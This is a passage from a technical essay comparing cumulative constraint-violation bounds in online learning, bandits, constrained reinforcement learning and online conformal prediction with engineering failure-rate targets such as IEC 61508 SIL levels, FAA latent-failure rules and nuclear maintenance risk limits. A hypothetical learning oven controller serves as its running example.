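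The adversary rotates the points on each ring so that the first one lies directly inward from the last point on the previous ring. The learner can therefore move to the next ring without a long detour.

For a horizon of 100 million rounds, and ignoring constants, there are 10,000 rings with 100 points each, which makes a million phases of 100 rounds. Each phase starts with a violation of about 0.0001, for a total of about 100. The violations are evenly spaced, so each quarter of the run contains a quarter of the total.

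This sequence is almost the opposite of the one that produces the largest possible violation in one round. Since a full violation rules out later violations, an adversary that wants a large total must make only shallow cuts. The known upper bound in two dimensions is of order T^(1/3), or about 464 at this horizon if we ignore constants, so a different sequence might produce a total larger than 100.

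With more dials, the same construction produces fewer but larger violations. The table gives the figures for 100 million rounds, again without constants.

| Dimensions | Number of violations | Rounds between violations | Size of each violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 3 | about 215,000 | 464 | 0.0022 | 464 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The omitted constants become important as the dimension d grows. The number of points that the proof guarantees on each layer contains the factor π^(d−1)/2^(d²), which is about 0.2 in two dimensions but only one in 225 million in six. With six dials, the proof guarantees even one point per layer only for horizons of more than 10²² rounds. A more careful placement of the points would probably shorten this a great deal. (The abstract of the paper prints the result with O, the symbol for an upper bound,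 but the theorem proves a lower bound, Ω.)

### Learners that explore

A learner that sees only the results of its own choices also violates constraints by testing options, and many bandit algorithms use optimism to decide when to test. They add a bonus to each option's average payoff so far, with larger bonuses for options tried less often, and choose the option with the highest total.

A common choice for the bonus is √(ln(2t²/δ)/n), where t is the round, n is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and δ is the permitted probability of error. If the learner stops trying an option, n stays the same while t grows, so the bonus eventually exceeds any gap in average payoff and the learner tries the option again. Liu and colleagues show that such algorithms return to bad options infinitely often because of the logarithm of t.

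Suppose the payoffs of the oven's safe and unsafe heating programs differ by 0.5, and δ is 0.01. Ignoring noise, the controller runs the unsafe program about 8 ln t + 21 times in the first t minutes, or roughly 132 times in the first million. It runs the unsafe program again each time the elapsed time grows by about 13%. Around minute one million, it therefore does so for one minute about every three months, and each violation is still as large as the first.

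The lil'UCB algorithm removes t from the bonus, which then depends only on δ and the option's own number of tries. A neglected option's bonus no longer grows, so the learner tries each bad option only finitely often, but the last of these tries can come very late. For two options with fixed payoffs and a small enough gap, Liu and colleagues prove that lil'UCB still makes an error of at least order t^(−1/4) in some late round t. Algorithms that permanently eliminate options limit the error to order t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. If the gap is 0.1 and we ignore constants, lil'UCB can still choose the worse option in round 10,000 or later, while elimination drops it after about 100 rounds.

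A simplified bonus of 1/√n after n tries shows where the delay comes from. Suppose the two options' payoffs differ by 0.3. The learner tries the worse option again only when that option's bonus exceeds the better option's bonus by more than 0.3. After ten tries, the worse option's bonus is 0.316, so the better option's bonus must fall below 0.016, which takes about 3,800 rounds. After eleven tries, the worse option's bonus is 0.3015, so the better option's bonus must fall below 0.0015, which happens only around round 438,000. The learner then tries the worse option a twelfth time. This try is the last, because it brings the worse option's bonus below 0.3.

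The oven would run the unsafe program for one final minute about ten months after installation, after a clean record of more than 430,000 minutes. An elimination method whose confidence intervals extend 1/√n on either side after n tries drops the worse option after 45 tries of each. It runs the unsafe program for 45 minutes instead of 12, but all within the first hour and a half, when a technician could still be standing by.

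Liu and colleagues expect optimistic algorithms to have lower regret than elimination methods at first but higher regret later, because optimistic algorithms keep exploring after elimination has finished. They suggest identifying when this switch happens before deploying such algorithms where the stakes are high.

### Multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning

The accumulating multiplier that made the 2012 gradient method oscillate is also a standard tool in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximize reward while keeping its cost under a limit. The multiplier sets the size of the penalty on cost. It rises while cost is above the limit and falls while cost is below it. The penalty is therefore largest just as cost gets back to the limit, so the agent keeps cutting cost well below it. By the time the multiplier has fallen to the right level, cost is far below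 the limit and starts to rise. The multiplier keeps falling until cost exceeds the limit again.

Suppose the oven's highest safe power is 0.4. Every minute, the controller changes the power x by 0.01 · (1 − λ) and the multiplier λ by 0.01 · (x − 0.4). Both stay constant if they start at x = 0.4 and λ = 1. If they start at x = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, both oscillate, and the oven alternates between about 314 minutes over the limit and about 314 minutes under it. The first burst peaks at 10 degrees over the limit, and the swings grow slowly, reaching about 16 degrees after 10,000 minutes.

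Regret and the soft sum hardly reveal the problem over those 10,000 minutes. The soft sum is about −420 degrees, as if the oven had been slightly too cool overall, and regret is similarly small, but cumulative violation is about 41,000 degrees, or 4 degrees per minute. If the designer sets the step size to 1/√T for each horizon T, regret and the soft sum both stay within √T bounds, but the average violation remains about 4 degrees however long the horizon is.

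Each round, the multiplier λ changes by the step size times that round's constraint value, so the soft sum equals the total change in λ divided by the step size. The soft sum therefore stays bounded as long as λ does, even if the power swings far above and below the limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this update as integral control, control engineers' name for a correction based on accumulated error. They added two other standard terms, for the current error and its rate of change, which dampened the oscillations in simulated robot tasks. In the oven example, adding the current excess x − 0.4 to λ whenever the controller updates the power shrinks the swings by about 96% within 628 minutes.

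The clipped method of Yuan and Lamperski uses only the term for the current error. On the diamond, this stops the oscillation but leaves a small error, because without one there would be no correction to balance the push from the loss.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note that all earlier regret bounds for multiplier methods in this setting let safe episodes make up for unsafe ones. Such bounds show only that a mixture of all the policies used during training is safe. In the oven example, the average power is almost exactly 0.4, but the controller is rarely at that power. Müller and colleagues add a regularization term that makes the policy and the multiplier converge instead of circling, and they prove sublinear bounds that don't allow this cancellation.

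### Online conformal prediction

Online conformal prediction uses a similar update to control how often forecasts fail. It puts a range around each forecast and adjusts the width so that a chosen share of outcomes, such as 90%, falls inside, and the rest are misses. An oven controller could forecast the background temperature this way and choose a power that is safe for every temperature in the range. The oven could then overheat only after a miss.

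Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the basic method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. If α is the target share of misses, the range in round t is just wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α_t of past forecast errors. After each round, the method updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − m_t),

where m_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next range, while a hit narrows it slightly.

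Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

m_1 + … + m_T = αT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

The last term is bounded because α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the range includes every possible outcome, so the next round is a hit and α_t rises. If it exceeds 1, the range is empty, so the next round is a miss and α_t falls. With α and α_1 equal to 0.1 and γ equal to 0.005, the number of misses never exceeds 10% of the rounds so far by more than 21, even if an adversary chooses the data. Over a million rounds, at most 10.0021% are misses.

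However, the misses can come in runs. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, so if α_t starts at 0.1, up to 23 misses can occur in a row before the range includes everything. Each hit raises α_t by 0.0005, which allows longer runs. From the same start, 200 hits in a row raise α_t to 0.2 and allow up to 45 consecutive misses, and 1,000 hits allow up to 134.

Misses are likely to cluster when conditions change. During a calm period, the forecasts are accurate and the method narrows the range. If the extractor fan then fails and the background temperature jumps far beyond anything in the past data, every finite range the method produces is too narrow. The controller would miss in every round until α_t fell below zero. Then, until enough new data had accumulated, the range would include every possible temperature in about nine rounds out of ten and miss in the tenth. The share of misses would return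 to its target, but in most rounds the range would be useless for choosing a power.

A larger step size shortens the runs of misses. With γ = 0.05 and α_t starting at 0.1, at most three misses can occur in a row. But each miss lowers α_t by 0.045, almost half its target value, so the range changes width abruptly and more often includes everything.

In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) address the choice of step size by running several copies of an online learner that start at different times and giving more weight to those that have recently done well. After conditions change, a new copy that isn't influenced by older data can take over. Their theorem limits regret over every window of consecutive rounds, for all window lengths at once. This regret measures how far the chosen widths were from the best fixed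 width for the window. It doesn't directly count misses, so a short window can still consist entirely of misses.

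## How does a vanishing average compare with engineering failure-rate targets?

Over a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours, the oven's bound allows 200 full violations. If each one is a dangerous failure, the bound allows 0.012 failures per hour. The most lenient international target for a safety function that runs continuously is fewer than 0.00001 per hour, so the oven's allowed rate is 1,200 times that limit.

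### The targets

That target comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, gas burner controls and railway signals. IEC (2022) defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety function under the stated conditions for a stated period. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest.

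The unit of the target depends on how often the function has to act. An emergency shutdown can sit idle for years, so its target is an average probability of dangerous failure per demand. For a function that acts frequently or continuously, like the oven's temperature control, the target is an average number of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing company, lists the bands from the standard's 2010 edition:

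| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^(−2) to 10^(−1) | 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) |
| SIL 2 | 10^(−3) to 10^(−2) | 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) |
| SIL 3 | 10^(−4) to 10^(−3) | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) |
| SIL 4 | 10^(−5) to 10^(−4) | 10^(−9) to 10^(−8) |

In IEC's example, an unprotected hazard would kill someone about once in ten years. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers this to about once in 800 years. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives a target of 10^(−3) failures per demand for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. For systems in continuous or frequent use, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, accepts no claim below 10^(−9) dangerous failures per hour.

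Aviation uses the same figure for its worst failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets lower limits for failures with more severe consequences. A failure that could injure passengers may have an average probability of about 10^(−5) per flight hour. The limit is about 10^(−7) if the failure could kill a few people, and about 10^(−9) if it could kill many. The FAA calls these figures guidelines, and a design that meets them may still need other evidence of safety.

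The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each can have a rate of at most one in a billion hours, or 10^(−9) per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance that a given one of these failures occurs at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%, so an airline that meets the target will probably never see that failure.

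### How long a √T bound takes to reach a target

To compare a √T bound with these targets, suppose that every violation is a full one and counts as a failure. A system with n rounds per hour completes nt rounds in t hours, so the bound allows C√(nt) failures, where C is measured in units of V. The average is C√(n/t) failures per hour, which falls to a target rate r only after

t = C²n/r² hours.

By then, the bound has allowed C²n/r failures.

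With C = 1, one round per hour and a target of 10^(−9), the wait is 10^18 hours, or about 114 trillion years, which is more than 8,000 times the age of the universe. The bound allows a billion failures in that time. Making the target ten times as strict multiplies the wait by 100 and the number of failures by ten.

The oven has 60 rounds per hour and a C of 10 degrees, or 0.2V. Its bound guarantees an average failure rate within the upper limit of SIL 1 only after 24 billion hours (2.7 million years), and it allows up to 240,000 failures in that time.

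More rounds per hour lengthen the wait, even though the learner gains experience faster. Take a flight controller that makes ten decisions per second, or 36,000 per hour. After any given time, the bound on its average violation per round is about 190 times lower than with one round per hour, because 190 is roughly the square root of 36,000. But it also has 36,000 times as many rounds per hour, so the bound allows about 190 times as many failures per hour. Reaching the same hourly failure rate therefore takes 36,000 times as long.

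If the target r is a failure rate per demand, the bound on the average rate falls to r after C²/r² demands, however fast the system runs. For Sizewell B's target and C = 1, this is a million demands, with up to 1,000 failures among them, and would take a million years at one demand per year.

More rounds per hour do help if the target limits the share of time a system is unavailable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a US air traffic control computer that could be unavailable for at most 10^(−7) of the time, or 3 seconds a year. A √T bound with C = 1 guarantees this share after 10^14 rounds, which take 3.2 million years at one round per second and 320,000 years at ten per second. The bound allows either many short outages or a few long ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that many short outages could be more dangerous, so the rate of incidents matters too.

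Bounds that grow more slowly than √T reach the target much sooner. The table assumes that every violation is a full one and that every constant is 1.

| Bound on failures after T rounds | Hours to reach 10^(−9) per hour, at one round per hour | Failures the bound allows by then | Hours to reach 10^(−9) per hour, at ten rounds per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 10^36 | 10^27 | 4.7×10^49 |
| √T | 10^18 | 1 billion | 3.6×10^22 |
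| T^(1/3) | 3×10^13 | about 32,000 | 6×10^15 |
| log T | 2.4×10^10 | 24 | 3.5×10^10 |
| constant | 10^9 | 1 | 10^9 |

Only the constant bound gives the same wait at both speeds. Even with a guarantee of at most one failure ever, the guaranteed average takes a billion hours, or 114,000 years, to fall to the target.

The published constants change these figures. For the projection method with two dials, the bound from Balasundaram and colleagues has a constant of 4, making the wait in the T^(1/3) row eight times as long. But that bound also covers many tiny violations. The method can produce at most 210 violations of a tenth of the maximum size or more, so if only those are dangerous, 210 billion rounds are enough to meet the target.

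A designer can also accept more regret in return for less violation. Balasundaram and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm by Sinha and Vaze whose regret grows like T^β and violation like T^(1−β), for any β between 1/2 and 1, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on dimension. With β = 3/4, the violation bound reaches 10^(−9) per round after 10^12 rounds instead of 10^18. However, the computation in each round grows like T^d for d dials, so with two dials and 10^12 rounds, each round would take on the order of 10^24 operations.

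### Testing instead of proving

Engineers can also support a claimed failure rate by running a system and counting failures. If failures occur at random with a constant rate r per hour, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−rt), which drops to 5% when t is about 3/r. Running that long without a failure therefore supports a rate below r with 95% confidence. For a rate of 10^(−9) per hour, the test takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. The wait under the √T bound, with one round per hour, is more than 300 million times as long.

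The same formula reproduces two run counts in IEC (2000), an earlier edition of part of the standard, for software modules with a record of use. Showing a failure rate below 10^(−2) per run with 95% confidence takes 300 runs, and showing a rate below 10^(−5) with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000. The standard also requires an unchanged specification and a known pattern of demands, since a record from one pattern of use may not apply to another.

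Testing many copies at once shortens the test for a failure-rate target. For the upper limit of SIL 1, the manufacturer needs 300,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 ovens can accumulate in less than two weeks if they fail independently and run under realistic conditions. Extra copies don't shorten the wait under the √T bound, because each oven has its own allowance of violations. Using 1,000 ovens multiplies both the hours and the permitted violations by 1,000.

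Testing would take too long to verify the stricter targets, even with many copies of a system running at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a failure probability of 10^(−9) in a ten-hour mission. The expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. They note that such systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten copies.

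Butler and Finelli also find that test time grows in proportion to the number of inputs per hour, as the wait under the √T bound does. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test and the target is 10^(−10) failures per hour, a system with ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system with one input per hour needs only 31.7 years, because testers can skip the idle time. A learner could rehearse in a simulator at the same speed, but to meet the same target at one input per hour, the √T bound with C = 1 requires 10^20 rounds, which would take more than 300 billion years.

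These calculations assume a constant probability of failure per input. Butler and Finelli point out that if this probability changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even longer. An online learner's failure probability can change with every update. The manufacturer could freeze the controller and test the frozen version, but the controller could no longer adapt and the learning theorem would not apply to it.

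Another approach is to combine several less reliable programs. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input. At one input per second, the system would fail about 10^(−8) times per hour if the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%.

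Experiments give reason to doubt that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli recount a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Testing very reliable programs is unlikely to settle the question, because coincident failures at a rate of 10^(−7) per hour would probably not appear in 100 years of testing.

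Littlewood and Strigini reach similar limits with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them with the test results. For an observer who starts with essentially no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The observer should therefore expect an even chance of failure within the next t₀ hours. An even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. An observer with strong prior beliefs could reach the same conclusion after a shorter test, but the confidence would come almost entirely from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini look for evidence that could justify such beliefs, such as a developer's record with similar products. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, their formula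 for an observer without prior information gives an 11/12 chance that the next system will also be reliable enough, which is far too weak to support a failure rate of 10^(−9).

After a million minutes without a failure, the observer would estimate about a 0.1% chance that the oven fails in the next 1,000 minutes. The √T bound with C = V = 1 allows full violations in all 1,000 of those minutes. The two differ because the observer assumes that failures occur randomly at a constant rate, which makes past performance informative about the future.

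### Reliability growth

Developers normally repair a system after each failure, so its failure rate falls during testing. Reliability growth models estimate the current rate from the history of failures. In the Crow-AMSAA model, a statistical version of the Duane model, the expected number of failures after t hours is λt^β, where engineers fit λ and β to the data. If β is 1/2, the expected total is λ√t, the same curve as an anytime bound.

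Real failure data can follow this curve closely. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which the 40th failure came after 6,380 units of running time and the 130th after 74,364. The number of failures divided by the square root of the running time is 0.50 at the 40th failure and 0.48 at the 130th, and stays between 0.48 and 0.56 at every tenth failure in between.

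Under the model, the current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λ/(2√t), which is half the average rate since the start. With λ = 0.5, the expected time to the next failure after the 130th is about 1,090 units. The growth model that Littlewood and Strigini fitted gave 1,054. The average interval since the start was 572, so using it as the estimate would have made the system look about half as reliable as it had become.

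The slope of the growth model's curve gives the current failure rate only because the model assumes that failures are random and that their rate changes smoothly. A learning bound makes no such assumption, so the slope of its ceiling does not limit the current rate. With λ and C both equal to 1 and one round per hour, the growth model predicts an average of 0.5 failures in the 1,000 hours after the first million, with about a one in 6 billion chance of ten or more. If there were no failures in the first million hours, the √t bound allows 1,000 failures in those next 1,000 hours.

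Even with this extra assumption, the rate takes λ²/(4r²) hours to fall to r, which is 2.5×10^17 hours for λ = 1 and r = 10^(−9). This is only four times sooner than under the √T bound alone.

Butler and Finelli try a more optimistic model, in which each repair cuts the failure probability by a constant factor. They fit it to an experiment in which six stages of repair reduced one program's failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. At ten inputs per second, a failure probability of 10^(−9) in ten hours requires about 2.8×10^(−15) per input. The model predicts that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

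They also consider a slower system with one input per minute, the same pace as the oven, and a target of 10^(−9) per hour. Even if testers could run the inputs 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them early. The faults that remain are harder to find and less worth removing. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

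A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long failure-free run can show that it has not. An online learner may adjust its decision after every round, and each adjustment raises the same doubt.

### What each figure counts

The conversion above treated every violation as a full-size failure. The targets limit the number of dangerous events, but the cumulative bound limits only the total size of violations, so it allows more of them when they are smaller. If every violation of size ε or more is dangerous, the oven can have up to C√T/ε dangerous rounds, and the wait for a target rate becomes C²n/(ε²r²). If 1 degree over the limit is dangerous, the wait for the upper limit of SIL 1 rises from 24 billion to 60 trillion hours. If any excess is dangerous, the bound doesn't guarantee a useful rate, however long the oven runs.

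A safety margin has the opposite effect. If the product and the oven can withstand 135 °C, exceeding the 80 °C limit by 50 degrees is never dangerous. The heater's limited power is then enough to prevent dangerous failures, without the learning algorithm or its √T bound.

If the 200 full violations come in one unbroken stretch of overheating, an engineer might record them as a single dangerous failure in 16,700 hours. That rate, 6×10^(−5) per hour, is still above SIL 1's upper limit. The √T bound also allows 200 separate failures.

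The average failure rate since the start can differ greatly from the current rate, because early failures keep the average high long after they stop, and a late burst barely raises it at first. Engineering targets are averages too, but an engineer who predicts a failure rate for a finished design normally has a model of how its parts fail. The learner's bound includes no such model, so the past average can't be used to predict the failure rate over the next hour.

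A failure rate is an expectation, so a system that meets a target of 10^(−9) can still fail on its first day. The √T bound of Sinha and Vaze holds in every run and requires no assumption that failures are independent or that tests resemble real use. It is therefore more robust than a test result, but it permits violations at a far higher rate.

With a high-probability bound, the excluded runs can raise the expected rate by as much as δn failures per hour, however long the system operates. Keeping this increase below 10^(−9) for the oven would require δ to be below about 1.7×10^(−11), so an algorithm with a typical δ of 0.01 could never guarantee the target.

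Finally, the bound counts only violations of the written constraint. IEC summarizes a study of 34 control-system incidents, in which the specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases. If the oven's limit should have been 70 °C instead of 80 °C, a controller that always stays below 80 °C never violates the written constraint but may be dangerous in every round.

### How much better than its bound a system would have to be

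An actual system may perform far better than its upper bound, as Yuan and Lamperski's clipped method should on the diamond-shaped constraint. The worst case may also require adversarial inputs that an oven would never encounter.

But even a large improvement on the bound would leave the wait for the strictest targets impractically long. If the actual number of failures were always a thousandth of the √T bound, the wait to reach 10^(−9) at one round per hour would shrink by a factor of a million, to 10^12 hours, or about 114 million years.

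The target is so low that a guarantee would have to rule out even a single failure, at least with very high probability. Thirty years of continuous operation is about 263,000 hours, so at 10^(−9) failures per hour the expected number of failures is 0.00026. A bound that allows even one failure in that time is therefore almost 4,000 times too weak, whatever its growth rate.

The bound alone can't show that a system does better than the bound, so this requires other evidence. Evidence from observation is again limited by the number of rounds tested. A run of 1,600 rounds, as in Sarkar and Sinha's network simulation, would support a failure rate below about 0.2% per round with 95% confidence if it contained no failures and the rate were constant. Under the same conditions, supporting a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million rounds.

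The √T bound is more useful when the target is modest and decisions are frequent. Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as a case where a moderately reliable machine could reduce risk, because human surgeons also make many mistakes. A bank that screens a million transfers a day makes 100 million decisions in 100 days. With C = V = 1, the bound guarantees that at most 10,000 of them, or 0.01%, are full violations. With the constants in Sinha and Vaze's 2024 theorem, it guarantees only that at most 0.8% are.

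Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 amounts to about four failures per hour at this volume. That rate could be acceptable if each failure costs the bank a small refund, but it is 400,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

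## How do safety engineers keep an average from hiding a peak?

The failure-rate targets for safety functions and aircraft are averages, so they could also hide a dangerous hour or a dangerous machine. Engineers and regulators in several fields usually address this problem by setting a second limit alongside the average.

### Protection systems between tests

Suppose the oven has a thermal cut-out, a separate device that switches off the heater at a dangerously high temperature. It may sit idle for years, so if its relay seizes, nobody notices until someone tests the device or the oven overheats.

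The chance that the cut-out has failed therefore grows between tests. If undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ and a perfect test is done every τ hours, the chance is about λt at t hours after the last test. It averages λτ/2 and reaches λτ just before the next test. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes IEC 61508's description of this curve as a saw tooth with its maximum just before a test.

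With a failure rate of 1.5×10^(−6) per hour and yearly tests, the cut-out's average failure probability is about 0.0066 and its peak is about 0.013. The standard's target applies to the average, so on this measure the cut-out meets SIL 2, which requires fewer than one failure in 100 demands. But for almost a quarter of the year, from about day 278 until the next test, its failure probability is above 0.01, in the weaker SIL 1 band.

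This matters most if the oven tends to overheat late in the cycle, for instance because the busiest season comes just before the yearly test. The chance that the cut-out fails when the oven overheats is then closer to the peak of 0.013 than to the average of 0.0066. Testing every six months would halve both figures and bring even the peak within SIL 2.

In this model, the probability rises in a straight line and each test returns it to zero, so the peak is always twice the average. The engineer can therefore calculate the peak from the average, and knows in advance when it will occur. Under a √T bound with C = V = 1, the largest violation can be √T times the permitted average, and it can occur at any time.

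Both figures for the cut-out assume thorough tests. If the yearly test misses 10% of failures, the chance that the device has one of these undetected failures grows for as long as it is in service. After ten years, the total failure probability just before a test is about 0.025. The ten-year average is about 0.0125, so the device no longer meets SIL 2 even on average.

The saw tooth describes hardware, which can break while idle, whereas software fails when it receives an input that it handles wrongly. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that a program with enough time to restart between demands is always available. The standard's average failure probability, which measures unavailability, is then zero, even if the program responds wrongly to some demands. A yearly test with the same few inputs would not find the error either.

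### Average and specific risk in aviation

The aviation target of about 10^(−9) catastrophic failures per flight hour is an average over all aircraft of a type and their entire operating lives. It could hide a few aircraft that are in much greater danger than the rest. The cause is often a latent failure, which gives no sign when it occurs. An aircraft whose backup system has failed this way flies normally, but one more failure could destroy it.

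Suppose a catastrophe requires both a latent failure of the backup and an active failure of the main system. If the backup has failed on one flight in 100,000, and the main system fails once in 10,000 hours, the average risk is 10^(−5) × 10^(−4) = 10^(−9) per hour, which meets the target. But on an aircraft whose backup has already failed, the risk is 10^(−4) per hour, or one in 1,000 for a ten-hour flight. Engineers call the risk in a particular condition like this the specific risk.

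The earlier US regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added limits for this case. If two failures can cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that:

1. further protection against faults is impractical;
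2. once any one latent failure is present, the average probability of a catastrophe from all subsequent active failures is "remote", which the FAA's guidance puts at about 10^(−5) per flight hour or less;
3. the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to at most 1/1000.

The average target still applies. The four designs below all have an average risk of 10^(−9) per hour, but only two meet the numerical limits.

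| Chance that the backup has failed unnoticed | Risk per hour once it has failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^(−4) | fails, specific risk too high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^(−5) | passes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^(−6) | passes |
| 1 in 10 | 10^(−8) | fails, latent failure too common |

The rule allows large differences between aircraft. In the second design, an aircraft with a failed backup has 10,000 times the average risk. But the rule limits both how great the danger can be and how many flights it can affect, while an average limits only the product of the two.

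The guidance offers a simple way to limit how often a latent failure is present. The manufacturer multiplies the failure rate by the exposure time, the longest the failure could go undetected, and keeps the result to 1/1000 or less. This limits the peak of the saw tooth rather than its average. A backup with the same failure rate as the oven's cut-out would need a check about every 667 flight hours.

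The FAA prefers designs that detect hidden failures automatically, or check themselves when the crew switches them on, to inspections at long intervals. It also accepts that the 1/1000 limit can be impractical when meeting it would require complicated maintenance between flights, because mechanics might introduce more faults than they find.

A manufacturer can avoid the requirement to minimize a latent failure by assuming in its analysis that the failure has already happened. The failure's probability is then 1, and the aircraft must meet the usual targets with the failure present. For a catastrophe, the specific risk itself must then be about 10^(−9) per hour or less.

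The same regulation also keeps another kind of average from hiding a peak. When a system failure affects the loads on an aircraft's structure, the required safety factor depends on the share of time the aircraft spends in the failed state, which is the failure rate times the average duration. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours and lasts an hour has the same share, 10^(−4), as one that occurs every 100 hours and lasts 36 seconds. But the frequent fault has 100 times as many chances to begin just as the aircraft meets a strong gust. The FAA therefore requires a safety factor of 1.5 for any fault that occurs more than once in 1,000 flight hours, however briefly it lasts.

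### Maintenance at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's risk changes whenever operators take equipment out of service. Analysts measure this risk as core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. A yearly average can hide a few dangerous days when, for example, an emergency pump is disassembled for maintenance.

Suppose the core damage frequency is normally 10^(−5) per year and rises to 10^(−3) per year during three days of maintenance. Those three days add about 8×10^(−6) to the probability of core damage, almost as much as the rest of the year. The average for the year is about 1.8×10^(−5), less than twice the normal level, although the frequency during maintenance is 100 times that level.

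Neither a ceiling on the momentary frequency nor a limit on accumulated risk would be enough on its own. If the only limit were a ceiling of 10^(−3) per year, the plant could do this maintenance ten times a year without exceeding it, and the yearly average would rise to about nine times the normal level. If the only rule were that each maintenance job could add at most 10^(−5) to the probability of core damage, operators could run the plant at a frequency of 0.1 per year, 10,000 times the normal level, for up to 53 minutes.

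The US nuclear industry's maintenance guideline, NUMARC 93-01, covers both quantities. This matters because operators choose when to take equipment out of service. They can postpone one job until another is finished, and they can use the plant's risk model to estimate the peak before they start.

### Missed deadlines in control systems

When a computer controls a machine, each new command has a deadline. A hard real-time system must meet every deadline, while a soft one may miss some, usually without any prediction of which. In *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (2001), Bernat, Burns and Llamosí introduced a category in between. They observed that most systems with hard deadlines could tolerate some misses if these followed a known pattern.

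A common form of their constraint allows at most m missed deadlines in any window of k consecutive deadlines, wherever the window starts. With m = 2 and k = 10, two misses in a row are acceptable if the eight deadlines before them and the eight after them are all met.

Control systems need such a limit because the effects of consecutive misses add up. *Weakly Hard Schedulability Analysis for Fixed Priority Scheduling of Periodic Real-Time Tasks* notes that many such systems tolerate occasional misses, but a repeated pattern of late results seriously compromises them.

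Suppose a balancing robot is tilted by 1 degree. Each command that arrives on time halves the tilt, and each missed one increases it by 20%. If the computer misses every tenth deadline, it misses 100 out of 1,000, but the tilt never exceeds 1.2 degrees. If it misses only 20 out of 1,000 but misses them in a row, the tilt reaches 38 degrees and the robot falls over.

Two constraints with the same average can therefore differ in strength. At most one miss in any five consecutive deadlines implies at most two in any ten, because ten consecutive deadlines consist of two groups of five. The reverse is false, since two misses in a row can satisfy the ten-deadline limit but not the five-deadline one. Bernat and colleagues work out exactly when one constraint is harder to satisfy than another.

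A √T bound does not imply any limit of this kind, except at the start. Suppose that C = V = 1 and every full violation counts as a missed deadline. The anytime bound allows three violations by round 9, and they can come in rounds 7, 8 and 9, so a limit of two in any ten rounds is certain to hold only for the first eight rounds. Any ten-round window that ends at round 100 or later can consist entirely of violations.

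More generally, the bound guarantees at most m violations in any k rounds, with m smaller than k, only before round (m + 1)². This cutoff depends only on m, so choosing a longer window does not help. For example, the bound guarantees at most 99 violations in any 1,000 rounds only before round 10,000, slightly short of the 10,080 rounds in a week of oven operation. A horizon-tuned bound guarantees even less, because it allows violations to cluster early.

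A window limit also does not imply a √T bound. With at most one violation in any 1,000 rounds, a learner can commit 1,000 full violations in a million rounds, the same number as under the √T bound. In 100 million rounds, the window limit allows 100,000 and the √T bound 10,000. The window limit keeps the failure rate from rising far above 0.1% but does not require it to fall over time.

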